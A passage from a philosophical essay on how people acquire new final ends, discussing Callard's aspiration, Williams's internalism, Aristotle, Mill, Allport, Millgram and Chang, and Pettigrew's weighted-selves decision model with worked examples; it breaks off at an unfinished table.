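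*Can Aspirants Love Themselves?* (Payne, 2026) draws an awkward consequence from this. Frankfurt later argued that to love oneself is to love wholeheartedly whatever one loves. A girl who aspires to be a concert pianist wants to practise but also wants to play with her friends, so on Frankfurt's view she fails to love herself. Yet few things look more like self-love than trying to become a better version of oneself. Payne responds by treating wholeheartedness as an ideal and counting progress towards it as a form of self-love. Payne also describes the girl as wanting to play but preferring to want to practise. This description uses Frankfurt's own terms and fits her well, so his theory may handle aspirants better than Callard allows.

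Callard concedes that she has not explained how people come to favour one side of an intrinsic conflict. Wolfson considers this a serious gap, because Callard claims that people resolve these conflicts by aspiring. The gap also matters for authorship. Jane could be a future music lover who is still sometimes bored, or she could be perfectly happy with pop songs but feel guilty because of her friends. Unless something about Jane settles which she is, it is hard to say that the change expresses her own will.

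### Williams and the reach of a person's motives

Bernard Williams's reasons internalism seems to confine people to the motives they already have. Harrison and Craig (1998), in the encyclopedia entry *Williams, Bernard Arthur Owen (1929–2003)*, give the example of justice. On Williams's view, the fact that justice requires something gives a person a reason to do it only if she happens to want to be just. Queloz (2024), in *Internalism from the ethnographic stance*, quotes Williams's preferred formula, that someone has a reason to do something only if "there is a sound deliberative route" from her existing motives to doing it. Those motives include her loyalties, projects, emotional reactions and habits of evaluation as well as her desires.

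Callard argues in *Proleptic Reasons* that an aspirant's reasons are not internal, because learning to value something new is not a way of satisfying the values one already has. Jane's weak liking for music cannot supply the reason either. Similarly, someone mildly fond of crisps has a reason to eat a few, but not to train herself to crave them.

Internalists can reply that deliberation does more than find means to fixed ends. Williams counted imagination as part of it, since picturing something more vividly may lead a person to gain or lose a desire for it. He also included working out what a vague aim amounts to, such as deciding what would make an evening entertaining. Jane could likewise imagine hearing what an enthusiastic critic hears in a symphony, and come to want to hear it herself.

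Callard thinks the comparison with planning an evening out fails. The person planning it knows why he is finishing his work early, even if he has not decided where to go. Jane's uncertainty affects everything she does. If asked why she was buying a bus pass to get to her music class, she would have to admit that she didn't really know, because she doesn't really know why she is taking the class. Imagination may not remove this uncertainty, for the reasons Paul gives about new kinds of experience.

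But Williams's formula requires only that Jane can deliberate her way to the action, not to a full grasp of music. Her curiosity and her admiration for people who love music can lead her to enroll. New experiences may then give her new motives, from which she can deliberate again. As Katsafanas argued, a single desire doesn't have to explain years of effort. The internalists have the better argument on this point, although they can explain only why each step was reasonable when she took it, and Callard wants a reason for the whole effort.

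Internalism also does not imply that Jane must think about her own motives. Queloz compares motives to eyes, which people need in order to see but do not find in their field of vision. Jane can simply think that a piece is worth hearing, even if she has a reason to listen only because of what she already cares about.

Internalism can explain how other people's demands create new motives. Queloz describes a suggestion by Williams that Miranda Fricker has developed. A mother tells her son that he has a reason to be considerate. This may be false when she says it, but he wants her respect, so he starts trying to be considerate. Eventually he comes to care about being considerate, which makes her statement true.

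Internalism looks least attractive when applied to someone who cares about nothing at all, because it implies that this person would have no reason to start. Payne asks whether that condition would be permanent. Callard's theory does little better with this case, because an aspirant needs at least an inkling of a value.

### Can someone aspire to be a gangster?

In *Self-Creation and Responsibility*, the next chapter of her book, Callard defends her claim that nobody can aspire to be a gangster. According to Thomason, Callard thinks any story about an aspiring gangster turns out to be about an ambitious one, who wants money and power and already knows what they are good for.

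Yet people can come to value such a life. Imagine a young man who joins a gang for the money. He copies the older members, hopes they will one day respect him, and pretends to enjoy things that frighten him. Ten years later he loves the life for its own sake. He thinks it good, feels proud of it, turns down safer ways of making more money, and considers all of this justified. He meets every condition in Scheffler's account of valuing, and he has worked for it as hard as Jane worked at music.

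Callard's best defence is that "aspire" resembles "learn". A person can come to believe that the earth is flat but cannot learn it, because it is false. Similarly, the gangster came to value the gangster life but did not aspire to it, even if the process felt to him just as aspiring feels to Jane. Callard could add that he may have aspired to some real goods in the process, such as courage or loyalty.

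This defence is coherent, but it weakens the argument for proleptic reasons. Callard must explain the gangster's ten years of effort by ordinary motives, such as admiration, curiosity and a wish to belong. If those motives are enough for him to acquire a new final end, they could be enough for Jane too.

In a passage quoted in the magazine The Point, the philosopher Kate Manne objects that aspiration in real life is often a matter of "securing an upgrade in relation to bankrupt moral values", such as a thinner body. The magazine's reviewer replies that it is condescending to restrict what working-class people may want. Callard could classify the pursuit of a thinner body as ambition rather than aspiration, but then her account would cover fewer of the people who would say they aspire to something.

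Callard's view of bad values also leads her to treat blame differently from praise. According to *Self-Creation and Responsibility*, people deserve credit for their good values to the extent that they aspired to them, and blame for their bad ones to the extent that they culpably failed to aspire to better. Hartman objects that a woman who makes herself more virtuous by following a plan based on her existing values would then deserve no credit, since she was cultivating herself rather than aspiring. The gangster's case is just as odd, because he spent ten years turning himself into a man who loves that life, but on Callard's account he is to blame only for not having aspired to a better one.

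## Other philosophical accounts of how ends are acquired

Callard's theory covers people who are trying to value something, but many people gain final ends without trying. Imagine a man who becomes a nurse because it pays better than his warehouse job. For the first year, he spends his shifts waiting for them to end. Five years later, he reads about wound care in the evenings, stays late with frightened patients, and turns down an office job at a higher salary. He never tried to care about nursing. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed at least five ways this could happen. They disagree about whether he had good reason to acquire the new end and whether it still depends on an older one.

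### Practice that teaches what is worth enjoying

Aristotle held that people become just by performing just acts. Burnyeat (1980), in *Aristotle on learning to be good*, argues that for Aristotle this practice is a way of gaining knowledge. Aristotle distinguishes knowing that an action is just ("the that") from understanding why it is ("the because"). A child whose parents tell her that it is just to share her toys believes this on trust. If they guide her to share often enough, she comes to enjoy sharing because it is just. She has then learned that sharing is just in a fuller sense than a child who has only been told so. Understanding why it is just comes later. As Burnyeat reads him, Aristotle aimed his lectures on ethics at people who already wanted and enjoyed virtuous action and needed to understand it better.

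Pleasure connects the practice to the knowledge. In a passage that Wolfson quotes, Burnyeat compares learning to be good with learning that skiing is enjoyable. Friends can tell someone that skiing is enjoyable, but she learns this in the strong sense only by skiing and coming to enjoy it. The child likewise comes to appreciate the value of sharing by enjoying it for what it is. On this account, she acquires the new end by discovering something true, not through argument or merely as an effect of her upbringing. The new end does not have to depend on an older one. She may have begun sharing to please her father, but she no longer needs that motive.

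But learners often don't enjoy what they are practising. A frightened recruit takes no pleasure in standing his ground. Aristotle concedes that brave acts can be painful even for brave people, since they lead to wounds and death. He also says that painful things stop being painful once they are customary, but this does not make them pleasant. The account may also be circular. If only someone who already values justice can enjoy an act because it is just, she cannot have first learned to value justice through that enjoyment.

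*The Learner's Motivation and the Structure of Habituation in Aristotle* offers a way out of the circle. On its reading, learners need not start with virtuous motives, because performing virtuous acts can show them something they could not learn by watching others, and this can change their motives. This helps explain how habituation can begin, but practice can also teach people to enjoy the wrong things. A prison guard who humiliates inmates every day may come to enjoy it. Burnyeat's Aristotle can deny that the guard has learned anything, just as Callard denies that the gangster aspired, but both denials depend on a judgement about what is really valuable.

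### Means that become ends

John Stuart Mill explains new ends by the association of ideas, without supposing that people discover anything. In *Utilitarianism* (1863), he observes that money is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles". People want it for what it will buy, but they come to associate it with everything it has bought them, until some want to have it more than to spend it. This desire can keep growing while their desires for what it buys fade. Mill thinks that power, fame and virtue become ends in the same way.

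Mill considered this process a blessing because without it, he thought, people would have only their primitive pleasures, which are fewer and less lasting. His own youthful crisis had begun when the aims he had been raised to pursue stopped attracting him. He also thought the process could be used to make people want to be virtuous, by leading them to associate doing right with pleasure and doing wrong with pain until they do right out of habit.

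A person may have good reasons to build up such an association, but the association itself is a cause, not a reason. It could attach a miser to pebbles as firmly as to money if pebbles had been around whenever his wishes came true. According to Mill, the miser still has an older end, happiness, which is the only thing anyone ultimately desires. But what his happiness consists of has changed, because he now wants money as a part of it rather than as a means to it.

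Mill argues that pleasure is the only thing people desire, yet admits that they desire money for itself. In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica*, G. E. Moore calls this a "naked and glaring contradiction". Mill defines happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, and money is neither. Mill could reply that a miser wants the pleasure of knowing he is rich, but then money is a means again. Or he could count anything people want for its own sake as part of their happiness, but then the claim that they want only happiness becomes trivial.

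The American psychologist Gordon Allport kept the idea that means become ends but rejected the idea of a permanent end behind them. *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (Allport, 1937) argues against Freud and William McDougall, who traced adult motives to a few instincts or drives. Allport used the term *functional autonomy* for the way adult motives grow out of earlier ones but stop depending on them, as a tree stops depending on its seed. For example, a man who first went to sea to earn a living may still crave the sea when he is a wealthy banker. A woman who never wanted her baby may look after it at first because she fears the law and her neighbours' criticism. Caring for the child gradually becomes a joy, and she stands by him even if he grows up to be a criminal.

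Allport also cited experiments in which rats that had learned a habit when hungry often performed it when full. In another study, W. C. Olson irritated rats' ears with collodion, a liquid that dries to a film. A month after the experiment began, he could find no trace of irritation under a microscope, but the rats were still cleaning their ears a great deal. These results show that behaviour can outlast the motive that started it, but not that the rats came to value cleaning their ears. Allport's examples of functional autonomy include tics and phobias, which people would gladly lose, so the concept is much broader than gaining a final end.

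McDougall had objected that if practised activities acquire a drive of their own, people should be passionate about walking and getting dressed. Allport answered that only unfinished skills have this effect. A toddler walks for the sake of walking and a new driver is eager to drive, but both lose interest once the skill is automatic. In his view, interest in art, science and love lasts because nobody perfects them. If this is right, the nurse should lose interest in taking blood pressure once he can do it without thinking, but not in comforting the dying. However, Allport concedes in a note that some people go on liking walks for their own sake. His answer also fails to explain why people become devoted to some things they never fully master but not to others, such as tax law, which few people love.

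### Ends that call for other ends

Schmidtz describes how someone could choose a new end for a good reason, unlike Mill's miser and Allport's sailor, who did not choose theirs. In a second version of Kate's story, she is a teenager who has no idea what she wants to do but badly wants a career. She decides to become a surgeon and later practises surgery for its own sake, not for the prestige. Schmidtz calls her aim of having a career a *maieutic end*, from the Greek word for midwifery, because a person achieves it by coming to have other ends.

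Kate need not be practising surgery as a means to having a career. Her reason for choosing surgery can differ from her reason for pursuing it, as the young academic's did with writing. She chose surgery in order to settle on a career. Once she has settled, she is no longer looking for one, so settling on a career cannot be why she operates.

On this account, Kate acquires her new end rationally, by ordinary means-end reasoning, and the older end disappears. But Schmidtz also thinks that people have an overarching maieutic end of finding things to live for, which does not disappear when they choose a career. One could suspect that Kate performs surgery for the sake of this end. He answers that it persists only because people can achieve it to a greater or lesser degree, and that someone may already have so much to live for that she should turn down a new project. His remarks on happiness suggest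 a better answer. He says that people become happy by pursuing things they care about independently. Similarly, surgery would not give Kate much to live for if she didn't care about it for its own sake. This does not settle whether a fixed-goal model could treat finding things to live for as its one permanent goal.

Schmidtz even tries to justify the overarching aim. People want to survive, and having something to live for strengthens their will to do so. Once they have such ends, they also need to survive in order to pursue them. Each end then supports another, and people don't have to accept a first end without justification. Schmidtz compares the initial, bare wish to survive to a launching pad, which does its job by being left behind. He argues that this circle is not vicious, because each step depends on facts about human psychology.

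Such a circle could form around almost any pursuit, so Schmidtz suggests ways to compare pursuits. People have more to live for if their work is difficult but within their abilities, and if others depend on them. A chess grandmaster may be completely satisfied and still have less to live for than he could have had, because his devotion to chess has weakened his capacity to care about anything else. This is sensible advice, but it judges an end by how important it feels to the person, so it might rate a cult member's end highly if other members rely on him every day.

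When no option stands out, Schmidtz thinks Kate should eventually pick one and hope to grow into it. He says people usually grow into an end through habit, not by an act of will. His account therefore gives Kate a reason to adopt some final end, but it still needs something like Aristotle's habituation to explain how she comes to love the one she picked.

### Learning from experience what matters

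Millgram (1993), in *Pleasure in Practical Reasoning*, describes Michelle, whose story closely resembles the nurse's. She worked for a company that looked after office plants. One tree had lost nearly all its leaves, and she tried to revive it because replacing it would have been expensive. She pruned it, watered it carefully and applied rooting hormone. When the leaves came back, she found it "a big thrill". She realised that she loved using her skill to bring living things back to health, and decided that her next job should involve this.

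Millgram thinks Michelle learned what to want much as people learn facts. Someone who opens the refrigerator and sees milk comes to believe that milk is there without inferring it from other beliefs. Similarly, Michelle enjoyed reviving the tree, and her enjoyment was a judgement that this was worth doing. She then generalised to other living things. Millgram later called this pattern of reasoning *practical induction*. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Elijah Millgram on the Philosophical Life*, he complains that people use their experience to work out the facts but discount it when they decide what to do.

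Millgram argues that pleasure was Michelle's evidence, not her goal, in reply to the suggestion that she had wanted pleasure all along and had found a new way to get it. Similarly, people who investigate something usually end up with more convictions, but they are after the truth. Someone who spent his evenings with persuasive salesmen just to acquire more convictions would have misunderstood what convictions are for. Another of Millgram's examples is Pat, a dancer who supported herself as a waitress, kept getting fired and cried all the time. She left waitressing because she took the pain as a sign that she was doing the wrong thing, not simply to stop the pain.

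If Millgram is right, Michelle's new end is rational in the way that a well-supported belief is, and it doesn't have to derive from an older end. Buckareff, in *Elijah Millgram, Practical Induction*, a review of Millgram's 1997 book, raises the objection that such reasoning is just prediction combined with an existing desire. A man who has enjoyed many pints of Guinness predicts that he will enjoy another, and he already wants a beer he will enjoy. Michelle may likewise have always wanted enjoyable work. Millgram answers that people entering a new area of life have no desire that matches what they are about to learn there, but Buckareff is not sure that this reply is enough.

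A desire for enjoyable work seems general enough to explain why Michelle looked for another job of the same kind, but it does not explain why she would mind if a tree died after she had left the company. If she would mind, she cares about something other than her own enjoyment. That would show only that she has a new end, not that pleasure was good evidence for it. People disagree far more about what is enjoyable than about whether there is milk in the refrigerator. Millgram says that different things are desirable for different people. This is plausible, but it makes it hard to tell when pleasure has misled someone, as Millgram accepts it misleads a drug addict.

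Henry Richardson gives reasoning a larger role. In *Specifying ends*, a chapter of *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends*, Richardson (1994) describes a way of reasoning in which a person makes a vague end more definite, rather than deducing an action from a rule or looking for a means. Someone who wants to be useful might decide that caring for people who are ill is what being useful consists in for her, not a means to it. According to his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, she can avoid choosing arbitrarily by looking for the version that best fits all her other ends.

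Garver, in a review of *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*, describes someone who wants to be a doctor, learns more about what this involves, and begins to prefer law school. Practising law is not a way of being a doctor, so this person has not made the original end more definite. The reason for the switch must be that law fits better with other things the person cares about. The older ends then together support the new one, even if the person does not practise law for the sake of any of them.

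This makes the change rational, but it favours ends that suit who the person already is. If the nurse cared only about money and football when he started, the office job would fit his ends better than nursing. He needs to have been moved by his patients before he can reason about how caring for them fits with the rest of his life.

Garver instead criticizes Richardson for treating the obstacles to reasoning about ends as inventions of philosophers. Garver thinks these obstacles can serve practical purposes. Mill, for example, wanted people to be free to try different ways of living without having to defend their ends in public.

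### Reasons that people create by committing themselves

Ruth Chang starts from cases in which reasoning about ends doesn't settle a choice. Suppose that the nurse compares his job with the office job and finds neither better. If the two were exactly equal, a small rise in the office salary would make the office job better, but he may be just as undecided after the rise. Chang calls such options *on a par*, meaning that they are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal.

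Chang thinks the prospective nurse can then commit himself to nursing, and that by putting his will behind it he creates a reason he did not have before. She calls this a *voluntarist reason*. Committing differs from picking a can of soup, because the shopper does not put her will behind the can she takes. Chang also places the change earlier than Paul does, since the nurse becomes someone new partly in making the choice, while Paul's prospective parent does so by living through the experience.

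On this view, the nurse's older ends made nursing a rationally permissible choice but not a required one. Callard's complaint about promises applies here too, since she would ask why he committed himself to nursing and not to the office. Chang can accept that he had no decisive reason, because her theory is about what people can do when they have none. She has more difficulty explaining why his commitment binds him. If he can create a reason by willing it, he can apparently cancel it the same way after a bad night shift. A commitment can give him a reason to stay, but it does not by itself make him feel anything for his patients. He would still need time on the ward to acquire the emotions that valuing involves.

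### Five explanations of one nurse

| Account | How the nurse comes to care about nursing | Is the change rational? | Does an older end stand behind it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | By caring for patients every day, he learns to enjoy doing it well | Yes, if nursing is worth enjoying | No |
| Association | He connects the ward with pay, praise and security until he wants to be there anyway | No, it is merely caused | Happiness, for Mill; nothing, for Allport |
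| Maieutic ends | He wanted something to live for, and nursing provided it | Yes, as a way of achieving that aim | The search for a vocation ends, but the wish for things to live for may remain |
| Learning from experience | He finds that helping one patient after another is worthwhile, and fits this into his life | Yes, if his experience is good evidence | None, for Millgram; his other ends as a group, for Richardson |
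| Commitment | He is torn over the office job and decides to be a nurse | Reason permits it | None that decides the matter |

Several of these accounts could be true of the nurse at different times. Association might keep him on the ward through the first year, experience might then show him what is good about the work, and the job offer might prompt him to commit to it. Schmidtz's account seems to fit him least, because he was looking for money, not a vocation. But Schmidtz allows that an end can be rational even if it simply grips someone, as long as acquiring it served an end the person had at the time. So the account could still apply if the nurse's life had felt empty when he worked in the warehouse.

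It would be hard to tell from his behaviour whether he learned to value nursing or merely came to associate it with good things. One possible test is how he responds to evidence against his methods. Suppose he is proud of a way of dressing wounds and then reads that it slows healing. If he cares about nursing because he has seen what it does for patients, he should drop the method and regret using it. If he is attached to the routine, he may resent the finding and carry on. Even this test is imperfect, since the mother in Allport's example stands by her criminal son, and few people would say that she has failed to learn something.

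A lottery win would be less informative. If he kept working on the ward after he no longer needed the salary, this would show that he does not nurse only for the pay, but all five accounts allow for that. Even on Mill's, he would still nurse as part of his own happiness.

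## Decision models for people whose preferences will change

The nurse never had to decide whether to become someone who loves nursing, but a person who foresees such a change has to choose knowing that her values may be different by the time she lives with the result. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew struggled for more than a decade over whether to adopt a child. He knew parenthood would leave him less time for his friends, which he would dislike, but he had seen some of them become parents and come to value time with a child more than time with him. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), he proposes a way to extend expected utility theory to such decisions.

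### A weighted sum of selves

Pettigrew divides a person's life into selves, each of which is the person at a particular time, with her own utility function. When the chooser lists the ways the world might turn out, she includes the utilities that she would have at each time in each of them. She gives every self a weight between 0 and 1, so that the weights add up to 1, and then calculates:

V(act) = Σ P(state, given the act) × Σ (weight of each self × that self's utility for the act in that state)

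Pettigrew's model uses the decision-maker's present probabilities but takes utilities from all her selves. He treats the two differently because all her selves want their beliefs to be true. A later self therefore has no complaint if the present one relies on the best evidence she has, but does have a complaint if the present one consults only her own desires.

Suppose a woman assigns a utility of 4 to having a child and 10 to staying childless. If she had a child, she would come to assign 12 to parenthood. If she stayed childless, she would later assign 9 to that life.

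| | Having a child | Staying childless |
|---|---|---|
| Present self | 4 | 10 |
| The later self who leads that life | 12 | 9 |

If the present self has weight *w*, the later self has weight 1 − *w*, and the totals are:

Child: 4*w* + 12(1 − *w*) = 12 − 8*w*

Childless: 10*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 + *w*

Having a child has the higher total when *w*, the weight on her present self, is below one third. If *w* is one quarter, the totals are 10 for having a child and 9.25 for staying childless, so she should have the child. If she gives both selves equal weight, the totals are 8 and 9.5, so she should not. If *w* is 1, only her present utilities count, and she should stay childless.

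The table leaves out what the parent would think of childlessness, because in Pettigrew's model each later self evaluates only the life she actually leads. This matters in his example of Deborah, who wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, the risk will be gone. But a mother who had conceived now would love that particular child, and would prefer having had him to having had a healthy child she never met. If Deborah reasoned only that she would be glad afterwards, she could justify conceiving now. The weighted sum does not support this if the mother who waited would value life with her child at least as much as the mother who conceived now would value life with hers. Conceiving now can then at best tie with waiting in the later selves' evaluations, and Deborah's present preference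 for a healthy child breaks the tie.

The relevant comparison is between how much the gardener values gardening and how much she would have valued bell-ringing if she had become a bell-ringer, so her gladness that she did not become one is likewise irrelevant.

Unlike the fixed-goal model, this model can represent final ends that a person does not yet have. But it treats the new utilities as facts about the future and does not describe how she comes to have them. It would represent Jane's years of learning to love music the same way as a pill that made her love it overnight.

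### Putting two selves on one scale

We can compare the parent's 12 with the other numbers only if they are all on the same scale. Pettigrew measures a person's utilities by the gambles she would accept. Suppose the parent gives 0 to the worst outcome she can think of and 20 to the best. She finds her life as a parent exactly as good as a gamble with a 0.6 chance of the best outcome and a 0.4 chance of the worst. Her life then has a utility of 0.6 × 20 = 12. But she could just as well have given the best outcome 10, which would give her life a utility of 6, because both scales describe the same preferences.

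Halving the parent's 12 to 6 changes only the units used to record her desires, but the total for having a child becomes 4*w* + 6(1 − *w*) = 6 − 2*w*. This is less than 9 + *w* at every weight, so the woman should stay childless no matter how much she cares about her later self.

Moving the zero point can have the same effect. If we subtract 5 from all the parent's utilities, her 12 becomes 7, and childlessness again wins at every weight. The shift matters because the parent exists only if the woman has a child, so it changes only one option's total. In a committee whose members stayed the same whatever it decided, moving one member's zero would change every option's total by the same amount, so their ranking would stay the same. The chooser therefore needs a common zero as well as a common unit.

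Pettigrew considers several ways to compare the utilities of a person's different selves, drawn from the literature on comparing different people's utilities. The economist John Harsanyi suggested imagining oneself as each person in turn and ranking the results. A person could try this with their possible selves, but Paul denies that people can imagine a transformed self accurately enough. Another rule sets everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. Pettigrew objects that a man could then raise the utility of a lemon ice cream just by thinking up more horrible tortures, since each new worst outcome would move the ice cream closer to 1.

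A third method lines up the two selves' scales using two outcomes that each have the same value for both selves. Pettigrew tests it on Aneri, who can train as a police officer or become a conservation officer for her local council. Police work would frustrate her now because it leaves little room for self-direction, but she expects to value conformity more once she has joined. She will presumably like chocolate and vanilla ice cream as much as ever, so they look like good fixed points. However, each outcome in the model has to include everything she cares about, including her career. As a police officer, she would value every life in the police more than she does now and every life in conservation less, whichever flavour came with it.

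Pettigrew's own proposal, the *matching intervals solution*, compares differences in how much a person values outcomes. Suppose the new parent judges that parenthood has risen in her estimation by as much as she used to prefer a life among close friends to a life without them. If her earlier self valued those two lives at 11 and 3, and parenthood at 4, then parenthood has risen by 8, to 12. If she now valued parenthood at only 6, the rise would be 2, and she would have matched it with a much weaker preference. A second match, for another outcome, fixes the rest of the scale.

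This would solve the problem for someone who remembered both selves well. But someone who is not yet a parent would have to rely on the comparisons that parents make between their earlier and later selves, and assume that her own values would change by a similar amount. Those parents may also misremember how they used to feel. Pettigrew mentions people who report lower well-being right after a calamity and soon report about the same level as before. They may have recovered, or they may have started to use the rating scale differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that research on how people with disabilities judge their own welfare suggests that such comparisons are difficult, and describes it as an open question whether any method for making them succeeds.

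### Choosing the weights

Even with a perfect common scale, the woman in the example would need to know whether *w* is above or below one third. Pettigrew finds few constraints on the weights, and thinks those are closer to moral requirements than to rational ones. Instead, he offers considerations to reflect on, most of them based on Parfit's idea that people have more reason to care about selves they are closely connected to. Two selves are connected if they share memories, beliefs or values, or if one made sacrifices that benefit the other. On this view, past selves can count too. Someone whose younger self gave up a great deal to make a family possible could give that self's wishes some weight, even after losing interest in having a family.

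Weighting by connection makes the model conservative. The more an experience would change a person's values, the less connected she is to her later self, and the less that self's satisfaction counts. The woman's present self and the parent she would become disagree sharply, so she would have reason to raise *w*, perhaps past one third.

Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that the model gives little practical guidance because it puts so few constraints on how much weight each self gets. In the published book, Fernando can bind himself to give a tenth of his pension to charity, but he knows that once he retires he would rather spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should bind himself, since he is more closely connected to his present self than to his retired one. Burri imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits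 now and will later prefer to give to charity. By the same reasoning, she should commit the money to portraits. Burri thinks it is at least as reasonable for her to give more weight to her retired self, whose values are morally better.

Pettigrew's formula allows this, as it allows almost any other choice of weights. It therefore cannot explain why many readers side with Parfit's young Russian against his older self, and that judgement has to come from outside the model. Burri still recommends the book to people who want practical guidance, because she doubts any work in decision theory could do much better.

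A chooser also has to know which of a self's desires are part of its values. Pettigrew describes Bill, a lifelong atheist who is terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. Pettigrew thinks Bill probably still values facing death without religion, and that terror is interfering with his decision, as a craving does when someone reaches for a chocolate. Brenda is an atheist who visits the Vatican, returns each day to stand before Michelangelo's *Pietà*, and finds God. On the way home she is fatally injured in a car accident, and she too calls for a priest. Pettigrew thinks her values have changed and that she can act on her faith.

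The distinction is plausible, but it depends on how each person came to want a priest and how settled the wish was. Both would behave the same way in the hospital, and neither would live long enough to show whether the wish lasted.

### Paul's complaint about later selves

Paul reviewed Pettigrew's book in the *Philosophical Review* in 2022. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, she doubts that people can compare utilities between their selves, and she also complains that his approach treats a person's future selves as third parties. Pettigrew more or less agrees with that description. In a later blog post, he says that someone in his position should treat himself as "a corporate entity, a collective, an aggregate of different selves".

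Paul's complaint does not damage the model if it is read as a claim about what people are. A person can average her present and future utilities without believing that she is a committee, just as she can save for retirement without believing it. But the complaint also points to a real difference between a committee's decision and the woman's. When a committee compromises, its members already exist, and each can demand a fair share of influence. The parent in the example will never exist if the woman stays childless, so no one will have been outvoted. She is deciding whether such a self should exist and whether she should become it.

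Pettigrew can put her answer into the formula as a low or high weight. But she must then decide how far she identifies with the parent she would become before she can calculate, and that was a large part of what she wanted to know. This is less of a problem for Callard's aspirants. A woman who has spent years learning to care about motherhood need not treat that parent as a stranger with a claim on her, so the weighted sum describes her judgment reasonably well.

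### Bykvist and Briggs on whose preferences count

Pettigrew took his title from Krister Bykvist's article *Prudence for changing selves* (2006). Bykvist imagines someone who will prefer being unmarried if she marries, and being married if she does not. Whatever she does, she will wish she had done the other thing. One of Pettigrew's characters, a novelist called Cheragh, has a similar problem. Writing her book would raise her literary standards so much that she would regret having written it, but if she doesn't write it, she will regret not writing it.

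Bykvist's solution is that how a person would have felt about a life she never led is irrelevant to what is prudent for her. What counts is how she feels about a life while she is leading it. Suppose the numbers are as follows:

| | Married life | Unmarried life |
|---|---|---|
| If she marries | 6 | 8 |
| If she stays unmarried | 7 | −3 |

On Bykvist's principle, we should ignore the 8 and the 7, which record what she would think of the life she did not have. She should marry, because married life would please her more (6) than unmarried life would (−3), even though she would sometimes envy her unmarried friends.

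The principle also avoids a contradiction. Bykvist explains in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* that the case is a problem for the idea that a person's own attitudes determine her well-being. If her desires determine what is good for her and her preferences determine what is better for her, the resulting judgments may contradict each other. With these numbers, married life is good for her, since she would like it, and unmarried life is bad for her, since she would dislike it. Yet if she marries, she will prefer unmarried life, so a bad life would be better for her than a good one.

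Bykvist's principle favours parenthood by 12 to 9 when applied to the years after the decision about a child. It gives the woman's present reluctance no special authority. This is reasonable if the question is which life would be better for her. But the principle would also favour taking a drug that made her adore a trivial pastime, as long as she adored it enough. A chooser who follows Pettigrew's theory could reject the drug by giving her present self a high weight, but the theory would not require her to.

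R. A. Briggs, whom Pettigrew credits with first raising the problem of comparing utilities between selves, takes a position between these. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Briggs prioritizes a person's actual preferences over her counterfactual ones, but not her present preferences over her future ones. If the woman has a child, her earlier reluctance and her later devotion are both actual preferences, while the contentment she would have felt as a childless woman of fifty is counterfactual.

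This explains why her present self should not simply overrule a later one. It is harder to apply in advance, because her choice determines which later preferences she will actually have. One could take each option in turn and count the preferences she would actually have over that life. If her present and later selves counted equally, the results would again be 8 and 9.5, and she would stay childless. Briggs and Bykvist both need the common scale that Pettigrew's model needs, since each has to compare how much different selves like different lives.

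### Outcomes that nobody could list beforehand

All the models so far begin with a list of outcomes. The walker with the umbrella knows that it will either rain or stay dry, but not which. People often know, however, that their list is incomplete. They may expect scientists to make discoveries that they themselves lack the concepts to describe. Decision theorists call this *awareness of unawareness*, and Bykvist (2019), in *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*, suggests reading Paul's cases this way. A prospective parent knows that there is something it would be like to be a parent and that it could matter a great deal, but she cannot yet grasp what it would be like.

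Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argued in 2022 that the epistemic problem is an instance of *awareness growth*, which Villiger defines as an expansion of the outcomes an agent can consider. For example, if the walker had only ever known rain and sunshine and then encountered snow, she would add a new outcome to her list rather than revise the probability of an existing one.

For a single choice, this may make little difference. Pettigrew handles it much as Dougherty and colleagues handled the durian, by describing outcomes partly by their utilities. In the example, the 12 could be the expected utility of a 0.8 chance of becoming a parent who gives parenthood 16 and a 0.2 chance of becoming one who gives it −4, since 0.8 × 16 + 0.2 × (−4) = 12. The woman's list would then have entries for experiences she cannot imagine, and the ordinary calculation would work.

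Planning over several years is harder, because people usually plan by reasoning backwards. They ask what they would do in each later situation they can foresee, and then choose the first step towards the best outcome. Suppose the woman plans to return to work a year after the birth, and her employer offers to hold her job open for three years if she gives up a promotion. Losing the promotion would lower her utility by 1. She would go back after a year in every situation she can list, so the offer seems worthless. But she may discover something about life with her child that she cannot now describe and that makes her want to stay at home. If she gives this a probability of 0.2 and thinks staying at home would then be better by 10, accepting the offer has an expected gain of 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1, so she should accept it.

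Awareness growth can therefore give people a reason to keep their options open even when they can't say what they would use them for. This supports Ullmann-Margalit's advice to take small, reversible steps. The woman would still need a basis for the 0.2 and the 10. She could look at how often other new parents abandoned their plans, as evidence that surprises happen and of roughly how large they are. Someone trying a way of life that nobody has tried before would have no such record. Villiger reports a more radical response from the philosopher Marcus Arvan, who advises people to cultivate resilience and accept that beyond a certain point they cannot plan their lives.

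Awareness growth also causes trouble for Pettigrew's model, whose recommendation can depend on how finely the chooser describes the outcomes. He illustrates this with two friends deciding whether to see a film called *Washington*. Maura assigns a utility of 3 to a biography of the president and −5 to a political drama, and Noni has the opposite tastes. Each is 75 per cent confident that it is the kind of film she likes, so each expects a utility of 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × (−5) = 1 from going. Staying at home is worth 0, so as a pair they seem to prefer going. But if they average their utilities for each kind of film, both kinds come to −1, and they should stay at home.

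A person's selves can disagree in the same way. Pettigrew considers adopting a girl called Sophie, who may turn out to be an introvert or an extrovert, and expects his beliefs and desires about this to change as she grows up. If he treats being her parent as one outcome, adoption beats not adopting by 2 to 1. If he distinguishes the two kinds of child and weights his three selves equally, adoption loses by 0 to 1.

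His remedy is to describe outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any past, present or possible future self cares about. Detail beyond that makes no difference. But someone cannot write such a description if she expects to start caring about things she cannot yet conceive of. She can add an entry for "something I will come to care about", but she won't know whether dividing that entry further would reverse the result.

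But a person's awareness can grow without her acquiring a new final end. The walker who discovers snow may judge it entirely by her old dislike of getting wet. A model of someone who comes to love winter for its own sake must also include a change in her utilities.

### What a chooser would have to know

| Model | What she has to supply | Could anyone supply it? |
|---|---|---|
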